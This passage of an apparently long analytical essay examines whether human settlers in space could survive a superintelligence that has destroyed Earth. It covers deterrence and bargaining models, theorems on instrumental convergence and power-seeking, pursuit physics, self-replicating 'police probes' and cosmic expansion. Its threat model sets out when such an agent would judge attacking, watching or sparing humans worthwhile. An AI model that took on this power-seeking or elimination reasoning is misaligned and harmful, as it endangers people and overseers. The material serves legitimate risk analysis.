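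Goldstein uses another game, in which fear can start a total war that neither side wants. If both sides limit the war, each gets 0.4. If both wage total war, each gets 0.1. If only one does, it gets 0.3 and the other gets nothing. If x is the chance that the other side wages total war, limiting the war has an expected payoff of 0.4 × (1 − x), and total war has an expected payoff of 0.1 × x + 0.3 × (1 − x). Limiting the war is better as long as x is below one half. An agent that put the chance of an all-out attack by the settlers at 60% would therefore launch one itself, although it would have preferred that both sides limit the war. Settlers who guessed this would prepare to strike first, and their preparations would raise x further. The dark forest hypothesis, discussed in a later section, applies similar reasoning to civilisations among the stars.

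Both works model AIs that are roughly as powerful as humans. Goldstein says that such models do not apply to humans who step on anthills. An unarmed settlement facing a mature superintelligence is close to the anthill case, and the settlement's fears would make no difference. The models are more relevant to the early years, or to a settlement that has its own advanced AI.

Fighting also destroys resources both sides could have shared. *Paradigm Shift* (Lake and Wan, 2025) describes how scholars moved from explaining war by the desire for victory to explaining it as a failure of bargaining. If each side has an even chance of winning and war destroys 20% of the resources, each can expect 40% from fighting, and a peaceful deal would leave them another 20% to divide. A deal is possible in principle even if the sides are very unequal. Suppose an agent has a 99% chance of beating a settlement in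 a war that would destroy 1% of the resources. The agent can expect 98.01% from war and the settlers 0.99%, so both would prefer any peace that gives the settlers between 0.99% and 1.99%.

The settlers and the agent might still fail to agree. If the settlers thought they had a 10% chance of winning, they would demand at least 9.9%, far more than the agent would offer. Goldstein expects disagreements over the odds to be common between humans and AIs, because AI abilities are hard to measure and there has been no war between the two to learn from. An isolated settlement would make this worse by hiding its strength. The two sides would also struggle to trust each other's promises. The settlers could promise never to build a superintelligence, but the agent couldn't be sure their grandchildren would keep that promise. The settlers would have little reason to trust the agent's promise once it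 no longer feared them.

Settling space might help a little with another of Goldstein's concerns, that humans and AIs would lack obvious places to stop fighting. He cites the economist Thomas Schelling, who observed that an island's shore is a natural boundary because crossing water is plainly a new act of war. The space around Mars could be a similar boundary. But an AI spread across many computers may not regard territory as humans do, and one that wanted the asteroids beyond Mars might not accept that boundary.

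Settlers might hope to deter an attack by threatening to destroy something the agent values. Salib and Goldstein give the example of armies that burn their own crops as they retreat. Turchin suggests that humanity might threaten to throw an asteroid into the Sun, though he admits that it isn't clear how. Losing an asteroid would hardly matter to an agent that could expect to gain a whole galaxy. Threatening to release a sealed superintelligence would be a much stronger deterrent, but it would also give the agent a strong reason to destroy that superintelligence before anyone could release it.

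Suppose the settlers would succeed in using their weapon with chance s if the agent attacked them, and with chance u, by accident or choice, if it didn't. The weapon discourages attack only if s is greater than u. A surprise attack by a far more capable opponent would probably keep s low, while u grows over time. If s is 10% and the yearly chance of unprovoked use is 0.1%, u exceeds s after about 105 years. The weapon might therefore protect the first few generations but endanger later ones. A purely defensive shield, if settlers could build one, would not have this problem.

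### Reasons to keep survivors alive

V includes any kindness the agent feels and any practical use it has for living people. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the legal rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Humans and AIs couldn't rely on a contract not to destroy each other, since nobody would be left to sue if one side broke it. But they could make billions of small exchanges, and Salib and Goldstein think the expected gains from future trade could give both sides a reason not to fight. Even if AIs became better than humans at every task, they might still pay humans to maintain their server farms, which would free the AIs for more valuable work.

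This is more likely to prevent the first war than to save settlers after it. With Earth gone, the settlers would have no courts to enforce their contracts, and the agent would already have shown that it could do without billions of trading partners. Salib and Goldstein accept that there would be no reason to cooperate at the limit of AI power. Suppose ten million settlers do useful work, and the agent would need 100 kilowatts to replace each one, a thousand times what a human body uses. Their work would save it a trillion watts, or about 3 parts in 10¹⁵ of the Sun's output. That is far below the one-in-a-trillion threshold above, so trade would rarely outweigh even a slight fear of the settlers. A settlement that cut off contact to protect itself from attacks by signal could not trade at all.

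A superintelligence might also keep survivors alive to study them. Turchin argues that it may want to study the history of its creators to predict what kinds of alien AI it could meet, and that it might find other uses for humans later. Since killing them is irreversible, he argues, it should wait. This argument would be stronger for the settlers after Earth's destruction, because they would be the last people available to study. But Turchin also calculates that a few milligrams of advanced memory could store the information about humans. An agent that wanted only the information could scan the settlers' brains and then kill them. Turchin himself recommends freezing or scanning brains if an AI must kill humanity.

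*An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* similarly asks an AI to preserve humanity for the AI's own purposes. One reader worried that this might replace a risk of extinction with a risk of suffering, since nothing in the request ensures that the people would have lives worth living. A reply essay with the same main title accepts some of the reasons for keeping humans but says they would justify keeping far fewer than are alive now. An AI that wanted to keep only some humans might find a settlement of a few thousand a convenient size.

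Turchin's most unusual argument is that an AI can't rule out being judged by how it treats humans. It may be in a simulation whose owners are testing this, or aliens and future AIs may decide whether to trust it based on how it treated its creators. He thinks the chance that it is in some kind of simulation is above 50%, though only some simulations would be tests of kindness. He proposes that the AI devote a millionth of its resources to acting benevolently, as insurance.

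In the decision rule, if w is the chance that the agent would lose its whole future by killing the last humans, sparing them is worth an extra w × L. Since L is now on both sides, its size no longer favours attack, and the agent should spare the settlers if w is at least as large as q. Nobody knows whether w is that large. An agent that takes a one-in-a-trillion chance of a human rival seriously has no obvious reason to ignore an equally small chance of a watcher, and an agent that ignores both has less reason to attack.

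Turchin considers the objection that these wagers might cancel out, since an unknown watcher could just as easily reward killing humans as sparing them. He replies that an AI can spare humans now and kill them later, but it can't undo killing them. That is a fair point, but the settlers could use the delay to grow stronger or leave. The possibility of a watcher also evidently didn't deter the agent from destroying Earth, though it may have expected to be forgiven as long as some humans survived. Turchin gives his message only about a 1% chance of making an unsafe AI safer.

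### If there were several superintelligences

Salib and Goldstein argue that many copies of an AI would act as a single decision-maker if they shared the same goals and could coordinate. Several superintelligences with conflicting goals would not, and this would change the settlers' position in ways that partly offset one another.

An agent that already faced nine rivals would have less to fear from settlers inventing a tenth, so q would usually be smaller. But the settlers could help one of those rivals by giving it a base or information, and the others might then attack them for it. Each agent would also have less to lose, because it would expect only part of the future. If ten agents expected equal shares, the threshold in the earlier example would rise from one in a trillion to one in a hundred billion, which would protect the settlers very little.

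Competition between agents could give each of them much stronger reasons not to attack. An agent that sent forces to Mars couldn't use them against its rivals on Earth, and the attack might reveal weapons or intentions it wanted to keep hidden. Each agent would therefore prefer that another one attack. Still, a single attacker would be enough to destroy the settlement. If each of ten agents had an independent 10% chance of attacking, the chance that at least one did would be about 65%.

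If there were several rival agents, each would find it harder to watch or capture the settlers instead of destroying the settlement, because the others would suspect that it wanted to use them. An agent might destroy the settlement to stop a rival from using the settlers, or because it expected a rival to reach them first.

The settlers would also have options that they would lack with a lone superintelligence. They could trade with one agent for protection from another, or threaten to pass on secrets if attacked. The agents might agree to leave Mars neutral, as states sometimes do with territory that none will let another have. Turchin's hypothetical watchers would be replaced by real rivals, who could observe whether an agent kept its promises to the settlers. The agent might need those rivals to trust its promises later. Their presence would help the settlers only while the agents still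 needed agreements with one another. Turchin expects his message to have little effect on two AIs at war for control of the world.

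## What theorems about instrumental goals prove

The arguments about resources and about threats both assume that agents with very different goals would have reason to do some of the same things. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any highly capable AI would try to keep itself running, protect its current goals and gather resources. For instance, an AI whose only goal is more paperclips would expect fewer of them to exist if someone destroyed it or changed its goal. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom refined the claim into what he called the instrumental convergence thesis. His list of widely useful means also includes greater intelligence and better technology.

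Bostrom later applied the thesis to human survival. In a passage quoted in Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), he wrote that even a superintelligence that wanted only to calculate the digits of pi would often have reason to acquire unlimited resources and, if possible, to eliminate potential threats. He added that humans might be threats and were certainly resources. Some writers instead expected powerful AIs to cooperate with people, because trade is also useful for most goals, while Frank Tipler expected AIs to leave humanity alone because resources are so abundant. Several researchers have since modeled the thesis mathematically, which makes it easier to see what each conclusion depends on.

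### Taking resources from a region

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models a single agent in a universe divided into regions. At each step the agent divides its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each. The resources it assigns to a region determine what it can do there, and an action may use up resources or produce more. A region's next state depends only on its present state and the agent's action there, and the agent knows what every action will do.

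The agent gives each region's final state a score, adds up the scores and follows a plan that maximizes the total. It is indifferent to a region if it gives every possible state of that region the same score. A settlement in such a region could flourish or die without changing the total.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the term "cheap lunch" for a series of actions in one region that returns the resources it uses and at some point yields extra ones. They have in mind projects such as solar panels, which take energy to make but later generate at least as much.

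Let u be the highest score the agent could get from all the other regions without any resources from the settlers' region. Suppose that a cheap lunch in the settlers' region would supply the resources for a plan elsewhere that scores more than u, and that the agent has enough resources to carry out both. Then, by the main theorem, every best plan takes resources from the settlers' region. A plan that takes nothing from that region scores at most u elsewhere. The settlers' region adds the same amount to the total score whatever happens there, so a plan that takes the resources does better.

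The same reasoning applies to an agent that cares a little about the region. If the region's best and worst states differ in score by D, the agent will still take resources whenever they make possible a plan elsewhere that scores more than u + D. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that their theorems will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious.

The theorem guarantees only that the agent takes something, not that it takes everything or kills anyone. An agent that put one solar collector in an empty crater a thousand kilometres from the settlers would satisfy it.

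The outcome is harsher in the paper's own example, the Bit Universe. Every region contains the same number of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disordered matter. The agent can gain one unit of energy by burning a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns the bit into an X. It can also spend one unit to change a 0 into a 1 or back. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. If those regions start with at least as many 0s as the settlers' region has bits, every best plan burns all of the settlers' bits or all but one.

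Suppose there are four regions of four bits each. The settlers live in one region, which the agent doesn't care about. The other three, which it values equally, contain twelve 0s in total. If the agent stays out of the settlers' region, it can burn six of the twelve bits to turn the other six into 1s. If it also burns the settlers' four bits, it needs to burn only four of the twelve and can turn the other eight into 1s.

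Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest modelling space travel by assuming that the agent's actions have no effect in a distant region until it has spent certain resources. Adding this condition to the four-region example gives these results.

| Energy needed to reach the settlers | Number of 1s at the end |
|---|---|
| Agent never goes | 6 |
| 0 units | 8 |
| 2 units | 7 |
| 4 units | 6 |
| 6 units | 5 |

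In this model, distance removes the agent's reason to travel to the settlers' region only if the trip uses at least as much energy as the region yields. The agent uses that energy only once, so a distance that kept it away from a region with four bits would not keep it away from one with four hundred. Distance therefore protects settlers better in regions with few resources, but they need resources to support themselves.

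The settlers are not safe even if the agent cares about their region. If it values 1s there, it sets some of the region's bits to 1 and burns the others, leaving at most one 0. Settlers whose lives depended on a particular pattern of 0s and 1s would almost certainly lose it. Thorstad (2024) objects in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that an AI's designers could give the human region a high weight, so that resources would flow into it. That would stop the agent from stripping the region, but it would also make the agent want more 1s there, whatever pattern the settlers need. The designers would have to make the agent value the settlers' own wishes, which is much harder to specify.

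### What distance changes

The agent needs more resources to reach a more distant region and may gain less from it, since moving material back across space uses energy. The agent can avoid some of this loss by using material where it finds it, for instance to build probes for the next region.

The theorem, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares state it, also doesn't cover many long-distance trips. Their definition of a cheap lunch requires every step to return what it used, but a ship burns fuel for months before it brings anything back. The theorem covers such a trip only if one step is long enough to include all of it. The table suggests that the conclusion doesn't need this condition, because an agent that maximises its final score will accept an early loss if it later recovers more.

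Only final states count in the model, so resources that arrive after a thousand years are worth as much as resources that arrive tomorrow, provided the agent still has time to use them. An agent that discounted the future would value the later resources less.

The assumption that regions are separate becomes more realistic with distance. Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede that the real world has no sharp boundaries between regions, so what an agent does in one can affect others. This is a serious problem when modeling people and machines that share Earth, but a much smaller one when modeling Earth and Mars.

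The two remaining assumptions are that the agent cares little or nothing about the settlers' region and that it has a further use for resources. Neither depends on how far away the settlers live. An agent that wanted only to finish a calculation, and has finished it, already has the highest score it can get. No plan can then score higher than u, so the theorem doesn't apply.

### Keeping options open

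Another group of theorems concerns power. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith, Shah and colleagues, 2021) measures an agent's power in a given state by how well it could do from there, averaged across the many goals it might have. The following decision shows the basic idea.

Suppose an AI can shut down, which leads to outcome S, or keep running and then choose between outcomes A and B. If we know nothing about its goals, there are six equally likely ways it could rank the three outcomes. Running is best in the four rankings with A or B at the top, and shutting down is best in the other two. If running led to a choice of 99 outcomes, shutting down would be best in one ranking in a hundred.

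The theorem generalises this count. Suppose the futures available after one action include a copy of those available after another, once the outcomes are relabelled. Then, whatever we believe about the agent's goals, swapping rewards between outcomes favours the action with more futures at least as often as it favours the other. Under some further conditions, that action is therefore at least as likely to be best for most goals.

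An action that leads to more power in this sense is not always more likely to be best, because gaining power can be a detour. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, yet the second action is more likely to be best.

These results concern agents that choose perfectly. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends them to a wide range of imperfect agents, including any whose decisions depend only on the expected utility of outcomes. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) uses the theory to predict that trained systems will tend to seek power for most settings of their reward, but only insofar as they optimise the reward they were trained on. Thorstad points out that training may instead give a system a complicated set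 of internal goals that differ from its reward.

He also questions the counting of states. In his example, the designers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the AI can never leave and in which it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour entering it. A sophisticated AI would presumably notice that these states are all much the same and treat Dreamland like being switched off. If so, the number of states in a model is a poor guide to what the AI will do. The objection also applies to survivors in space, since a modeller could describe their destruction as one outcome or as a million.

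### What agents with random goals would choose

Gallow distinguishes Bostrom's claim that resources or power would be useful to an agent from his claim that the agent would try to get them. The first may be true, but the second doesn't follow from it. Being a billionaire would help Gallow with many of his aims, but he doesn't try to become one because he values his time more than the money. Sharadin makes a related objection in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that the thesis needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. If any increase in the chance of success counts, then killing settlers who pose a one-in-a-trillion danger promotes almost every open-ended goal, but so do countless other actions.

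To test the thesis, Gallow supposes that a superintelligence's desires are chosen at random and asks what it would do. In a single choice between two actions, it is equally likely to prefer either. With n actions, each has a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ of being chosen, as long as the agent may also have preferences about its own actions. If the agent chose once between attacking a settlement, watching it and ignoring it, the chance of an attack would therefore be at least 25%. This figure mostly reflects ignorance about the agent. If we replaced "ignore" with ten projects it could pursue instead, the minimum would fall to about 0.05%.

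Gallow finds that an agent whose desires are unknown is more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance, actions that allow more choices later, and, in many decisions, actions that preserve its present desires. The bias toward leaving less to chance can be small. In one of his examples, three actions that leave different amounts to chance have probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29% of being chosen.

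None of these biases clearly favours killing people. The future might be more predictable without humans, but the outcome of an attack could depend on how they respond, so attacking might leave more to chance than doing nothing. Humans might also threaten the agent and close off some of its choices, but other thinking beings create new decisions for it to make too. A bias towards more choices also differs from a bias towards safety. Gallow describes an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. The bias towards more choices makes the agent more likely to play Russian roulette.

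The bias towards preserving desires matters most for long pursuits, because an agent that sends machines to another star may have to keep its goal for decades or centuries. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. It only requires the agent to take the means to goals it has, and an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it. If so, a hostile agent might stop being hostile before its machines arrived, though the argument gives settlers no reason to expect that.

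Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the thesis. He assumes that an agent maximises expected utility and that, before we learn anything about its goals, we should treat all outcomes alike. He then asks which situations the agent would prefer. If one situation lets the agent do everything it could do in another, and more, the agent is more likely to choose the first. If the extra options extend its abilities in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose the first. Staying alive and gaining free information fit this pattern, and all-purpose resources such as energy fit it with some idealisation.

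Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of situations and still predict which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose. His proof works for any number of outcomes above two. In the four-outcome case, the agent can either remove one outcome and face equal chances of the other three, or raise the chance of one outcome to 1/2 and leave the others at 1/6 each. The table gives the agent's expected utility for two kinds of goal.

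| | Remove one outcome | Make one outcome likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

We can't tell whether an agent would attack a settlement without knowing what the agent wants. An attack might rule out a future in which the settlers build a rival, which could appeal to an agent that is easy to please and wants only to avoid one bad outcome. But the attack would also use machines that could have improved the agent's chance of getting the future it likes best, which is what an agent that is hard to please wants.

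### Whether the theorems cover an attack on a weak settlement

The model of Benson-Tilsen and Soares cannot represent settlers as a threat to anything outside their own region. What happens in a region affects other regions only through the resources the agent sends to that region or takes from it. In the model, settlers could damage machines that came to their region, but they could not steer an asteroid into a factory elsewhere or launch a rival superintelligence. If the region yields nothing worth the trip, the theorems give the agent no reason to go there. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that they model competing agents only crudely.

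Turner and colleagues come closer to the question when they suggest that optimal agents would accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment", but they offer this as a conjecture, and Thorstad notes that they give little argument for it. Tarsney says he hasn't worked out when seeking power means taking it from others. He imagines friends ordering a pizza, each of whom would accept whatever toppings any of the others suggested. Each friend has complete power over the pizza without disempowering anyone else. Power becomes at least partly a contest when agents want different things and won't give way, which is probably how a hostile superintelligence and human survivors would behave.

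Some of this mathematics supports Turchin's advice that an AI should wait before doing anything irreversible. Suppose an agent can destroy a settlement at any date with equal ease and certainty, and doesn't care when it does so. If it waits, it can still kill the settlers, ignore them, watch them or trade with them, while attacking now leaves only the first option. Waiting is at least as good under every ranking of these four outcomes, and strictly better under the three-quarters of rankings that don't put killing first.

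If the settlers could use the delay to escape or grow stronger, waiting might also remove some of the agent's options. Neither set of options would then contain the other, so the theorems would not determine the choice.

An agent's incentive to seek power also depends on how much it already has. Tarsney argues that nearly all expected-utility maximisers would find absolute power attractive, and near-absolute power almost as attractive. The attraction is greatest for an agent that has little control and a good chance of gaining a great deal. An agent that had already conquered Earth would have near-absolute power, so the desire for more would give it little reason to destroy a weak settlement.

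Two of Thorstad's broader criticisms have less force for settlers than for people deciding whether to build an AI. He argues that the theorems neglect careful designers and the possibility that a very intelligent agent would understand and care about morality. If a superintelligence had killed everyone on Earth, both safeguards would already have failed. He also argues that a reason to seek some power is not a reason to seek it to a catastrophic degree. This applies in space too, since an agent could want more energy without expanding as far as a distant settlement.

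The theorems therefore support the resource argument only under narrow conditions. If an agent maximises a total score, cares too little about a settlement's region and can gain more there than the trip uses up, it will take something from the region. None of the theorems proves that an agent would cross space to destroy people who had nothing it wanted, though it might still do so out of fear if its machines could reach them easily enough.

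## How distance and speed affect a chase

In the theorems, distance matters only because an agent needs energy to cross it. Crossing it also takes time, which survivors might hope to use to get away. In the interview *Anders Sandberg on war in space, whether civilizations age*, the futures researcher says that distance makes a target safer, because a missile fired at Mars would take months to arrive and the target could move in the meantime. This would help a ship or a free-floating habitat against a missile that can't steer, but a city on Mars can't move. A machine travelling at 1% of the speed of light would cover the greatest distance between Earth and Mars in about 37 hours. People who wanted a longer delay would have to leave the solar system.

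### Where a pursuer catches a ship

Suppose a ship leaves at speed v1, and a faster pursuer follows it T years later at speed v2. After t years the ship has covered a distance of v1 × t and the pursuer v2 × (t − T). The pursuer draws level when these distances are equal, which happens at t = v2 × T / (v2 − v1). Multiplying this time by the ship's speed gives the distance from the start:

d = v1 × v2 × T / (v2 − v1)

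If we write speeds as fractions of the speed of light, d is in light-years. A ship that travels at 0.1 with a 50-year start gets 6.25 light-years from Earth before a pursuer at 0.5 catches it, and the chase lasts 12.5 years. A ship that travels at 0.99 with a 10-year start gets about 1,100 light-years before a pursuer at 0.999 catches it, and the chase lasts about 1,100 years. Clocks on that ship run about seven times slower than clocks on Earth, so the people aboard would experience about 157 years between departure and capture.

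The faster ship stays ahead for so long because the pursuer gains less than a hundredth of a light-year on it each year. More speed would hardly help the pursuer, because even a beam of light sent ten years after the ship would travel 990 light-years before reaching it. A pursuer no faster than the ship would never catch it, as long as the ship kept going.

The formula assumes that both craft reach full speed immediately and the pursuer knows the ship's course. The next section covers whether a pursuer could find the ship.

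### Why stopping loses the lead

Sooner or later the people on the ship will probably need to stop, to settle or to collect raw materials. If they stop at distance D, they arrive after D/v1 years and the pursuer arrives after T + D/v2 years. The time they have to themselves is

T − D × (1/v1 − 1/v2)

If the pursuer is faster, the settlers' time before it arrives can never be more than T. The ship travelling at 0.1c would reach Proxima Centauri after 42 years, before the pursuer had left, but the pursuer would arrive about 16 years after the ship. The ship travelling at 0.99c could settle 100 light-years away and have about nine years before the pursuer arrived. Flying further wouldn't give the settlers more time, because the pursuer gains on them all the way.

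Stopping along the way doesn't solve the problem either, since a ten-year stop to make fuel uses up a ten-year lead. JordanStone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, warns that self-replicating probes moving at near light speed could find and destroy life throughout a galaxy. A commenter on the essay imagined that people might outlast a disaster spreading at the speed of light, but only as a thin shell moving outward forever ahead of it. They would need a good head start and could rarely stop to build more ships.

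### Why machines would probably be faster

A pursuer that carries no people can be much lighter than a crewed ship. Hein (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence Probes for Interstellar Exploration and Colonization*, uses a figure of about 100 tonnes of spacecraft per passenger. He cites an estimate that an interstellar voyage needs at least 20,000 people, which implies a ship of at least two million tonnes. His design for a probe with the computing power of one human brain would weigh about 260 tonnes with the technology he expects around 2050, and he thinks the mass could fall to dozens of tonnes by about 2060.

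Hein cautions that nobody knows whether a computer able to run a human-level AI would be lighter than what a human needs. A superintelligence might need far more computing power than one brain, although a probe could carry the plans for a larger computer and build it on arrival. Hein's probe also switches its AI off between stars because its solar panels get no power there. It could fly to a planet where people had settled, but it would need another power source to follow a ship that kept changing course.

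Machines can also withstand much greater acceleration than people can. A fixed launcher that accelerated people at the rate of Earth's gravity would take almost seven months to bring them to half the speed of light. It would have to push them for 0.15 light-years, about 9,500 times the distance from Earth to the Sun. If it launched a machine that could withstand 10,000 times that acceleration, it would have to push the machine for slightly less than the distance from Earth to the Sun.

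Braking makes mass even more important, since a craft that stops itself with rockets must carry the fuel. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, calculate that a probe with fusion rockets needs a launch mass of about 670 kg for each kilogram that arrives if it must stop from half the speed of light. That launch mass rises to about 450 tonnes per kilogram at 0.8 of light speed and about 43 billion tonnes at 0.99.

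### Sending probes everywhere at once

Armstrong and Sandberg studied how easily a civilisation could send self-replicating probes to every galaxy it could reach. They suppose that machines take Mercury apart and turn it into a swarm of solar collectors. Each batch of collectors powers the mining for the next, so taking the planet apart takes only 31 years. The swarm then powers launchers that fire the probes straight at their targets. The probes don't need to hop from star to star, because a longer trip through empty space takes more time but hardly any more fuel.

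In Armstrong and Sandberg's design, the part of each probe that arrives and copies itself weighs 30 grams, including its AI and arms. They base this partly on acorns, which can weigh as little as a gram and still grow into an oak that makes more acorns. Their upper limit is 500 tonnes, from a cautious 1980 design. Their results for three kinds of braking rocket follow, with distances converted to light-years.

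| | Fission | Fusion | Antimatter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch speed, as a fraction of light speed | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| Mass of each probe at launch | 35 tonnes | 15 tonnes | 5 kg |
| Greatest distance reached (billion light-years) | 4.0 | 7.6 | 13.3 |
| Galaxies reached | 116 million | 762 million | 4.1 billion |
| Probes launched | 231 million | 1.5 billion | 165 billion |
| Time for the swarm to supply the energy, 30-gram payload | 30 minutes | 6 hours | 2.3 hours |
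| The same, 500-tonne payload | 938 years | 11,400 years | 4,390 years |

The same method works inside one galaxy. A fusion probe with a 30-gram payload that only has to stop from half the speed of light weighs about 20 kg at launch. On the paper's assumptions, launching two of these probes to each of the Milky Way's roughly 250 billion stars would use about 37 minutes of the swarm's output. The last would arrive after roughly 150,000 years.

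An agent that sent probes to every star would not need to know where the survivors had gone. The distance d in the chase formula is also the distance beyond which the probes arrive first. If a ship left at 10% of the speed of light and the probes followed 50 years later at 50%, the probes would be first to any star more than 6.25 light-years away. They would reach nearer stars less than 50 years after the settlers. An agent that wanted the resources of those stars would send the probes anyway, so it would hardly need a separate motive to pursue the survivors.

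Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that a criminal or oppressed group might flee a dominant civilisation, either by leaving too fast for anyone to catch or by scattering in so many directions that some ships get through. They argue that the best way to prevent this is to fill most of the reachable universe with "police probes" before the fugitives get there. The probes could stay hidden and do nothing until someone arrived.

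These figures describe what known physics seems to allow, but nobody can yet build such machines. Armstrong and Sandberg say that small changes to their assumptions about rocket efficiency and dust would greatly increase the energy and material needed. At 0.99 of light speed, a speck weighing about a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade. They plan for 40 antimatter probes per galaxy so that one should survive, and they say that ten times as much large dust would make it hard to get beyond the nearest galaxies.

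Dust is much denser inside the Milky Way than between galaxies and would slow or destroy pursuers, but it would be more dangerous to a ship full of people. The paper's probes fold up to expose only one square centimetre to the dust, while a ship ten metres across would expose nearly a million times that area.

### When expansion separates galaxies

The effects described so far only delay a pursuer, but the expansion of the universe could in principle make the survivors permanently safe. The space between groups of galaxies is stretching at an accelerating rate, and Ord calculates that distances will eventually double every 12 billion years. The affectable universe, meaning the region that something leaving Earth now could ever reach, therefore includes only the roughly 20 billion galaxies that are now within 16.5 billion light-years.

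Ord calculates that in about 150 billion years, nothing will be able to cross from one group of galaxies to another, so a disaster in one group will no longer be able to spread to others. He cites earlier estimates of 100 and 175 billion years. The expansion of the universe will never separate the 55 galaxies of our Local Group, because gravity holds them together. Expansion would therefore not protect a refuge anywhere in the Milky Way or Andromeda.

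People sometimes think two ships can achieve this separation simply by flying apart. Another commenter on JordanStone's essay suggested that probes moving apart at nearly twice the speed of light could reduce the risk of extinction permanently to zero. A reply pointed out the mistake. If two probes leave the same place in opposite directions at 0.7 of light speed, the gap between them does grow by 1.4 light-years a year as seen from that place. But speeds near that of light don't simply add. For speeds u and v, as fractions of light speed, the speed of one probe measured from the other is

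(u + v) / (1 + u × v) = 1.4 / 1.49 ≈ 0.94

Each probe is still slower than light from the other's point of view, so a signal can catch it. A signal sent one year after the probes parted would arrive about 5.7 years after they parted, by clocks at the starting point. The person who replied, relying on an answer from OpenAI's o3 model, said the expansion of the universe would cut the probes off from each other after 20 billion years. It would happen sooner if both probes held their speed. Based on Ord's figures, the last signal that could get through would leave after roughly 3 billion years.

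### The head start an escape would need

Ord shows that a craft travelling at a constant fraction of light speed can reach that same fraction of 16.5 billion light-years, measured by where galaxies are today. The chase formula still holds on this map. A ship therefore escapes for good if the formula puts the catching point beyond the ship's own limit, which requires a head start of about

T > 16.5 billion years × (v2 − v1) / v2

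The ship travelling at 0.99 times the speed of light, chased at 0.999, would need a head start of about 150 million years to escape. With a head start of only ten years, its speed would have to be within one part in 1.6 billion of the pursuer's. The ship travelling at 0.1, chased at 0.5, would need a head start of more than 25 billion years, allowing for the expansion of space during that time.

Even a ship exactly as fast as its pursuer would have few safe places to stop. Ord estimates that three galaxies move permanently out of reach each year. If both ships travelled at almost the speed of light and the first had a ten-year lead, only about 30 of the 20 billion galaxies it could reach would be beyond its pursuer's reach. Those galaxies would all be near the edge of the reachable region, and the ship would take many billions of years to get there.

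The expansion of the universe also gradually slows a coasting ship. Ord says coasting can cut its reach by as much as half. This explains why Armstrong and Sandberg's slowest probes reach only 4 billion light-years, when half of Ord's limit would be about 8 billion. The ship could keep its engines running or stop and accelerate again, but each stop would reduce its lead.

The escape also depends on dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion. Ord assumes that dark energy's density stays constant. If it weakened slightly, there could still be a limit on how far a pursuer could travel, but if expansion stopped accelerating, a pursuer with enough time could reach any galaxy.

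Observations from DESI, an instrument in Arizona that maps galaxies, have raised doubts about whether dark energy is constant. According to Centrum.cz's *47 milionů galaxií na jedné mapě*, the evidence for change is 2.3 sigma from DESI alone and between 2.8 and 4.2 sigma when combined with other measurements, depending on the supernova data. Physicists usually require 5 sigma to claim a discovery. Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues (2025), in *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025*, find compelling evidence that dark energy is decaying. In one model they tested, the data gave a 93.8% preference for a future that may end with the universe collapsing, which would bring separated galaxies back together.

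That percentage applies only to their chosen model. Space Daily's *In March 2025, DESI used nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars* (2026) reports that a 2026 result moved part of the evidence back towards constant dark energy. In *Dark energy could be fading*, Schilling (2026) calls a collapse a remote possibility. A fuller DESI analysis, expected in 2027, may help settle whether dark energy is changing.

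### Who could escape this way

According to Ord, a ship needs about 0.2% of the speed of light to leave the Milky Way from our position, and about 2% to travel far enough for his limits to apply well. NASA's Parker Solar Probe, the fastest spacecraft so far, has reached about 0.06%, and only by falling towards the Sun. Voyager 1, which is leaving the solar system, travels at less than 0.006%. Outrunning a superintelligence would require far more than 2%, because the ship would have to nearly match the pursuer's speed.

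The energy needed is also far beyond what humanity can supply today. Ord puts humanity's present power use at 12 trillion watts. Bringing Hein's two-million-tonne ship to 0.1 of light speed would take all of that power for about 2,400 years, even with perfect engines and no fuel for braking. Reaching 0.99 of light speed would take nearly 3 million years.

The passengers would also have to survive the trip. The nearest large cluster of galaxies is about 50 million light-years away, and at 0.99 of light speed the voyage would take 7 million years by the ship's clocks. Ord expects such journeys to be particularly difficult for "flesh-and-blood humans". Hein mentions a proposal to send human cells instead and have an AI raise children at the destination, but those children would depend on an AI that nobody had supervised for millions of years.

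This kind of escape therefore suits a civilisation that already uses much of a star's power and can send minds or cells in very small craft. It would have to launch them before a hostile superintelligence had sent faster craft in every direction. People fleeing with technology close to today's could at best reach a nearby star, where they would be safe only if the superintelligence did not send machines there.

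## Whether survivors could hide or defend themselves

People who can't outrun a superintelligence could try to hide from it or fight off its machines. These aims conflict because a settlement needs a lot of energy to fight, and the heat from using that energy makes it easier to find.

### The heat of a settlement

Nearly all the energy a settlement uses ends up as heat, which the settlement can lose in space only by radiating it, mostly as infrared light. The earlier figures for food and crops imply that each person needs 10 kilowatts of light, so 10,000 people need at least 100 megawatts. To radiate that much at room temperature, the settlement needs an outer surface of about 250,000 square metres, the area of a sphere 280 metres across.

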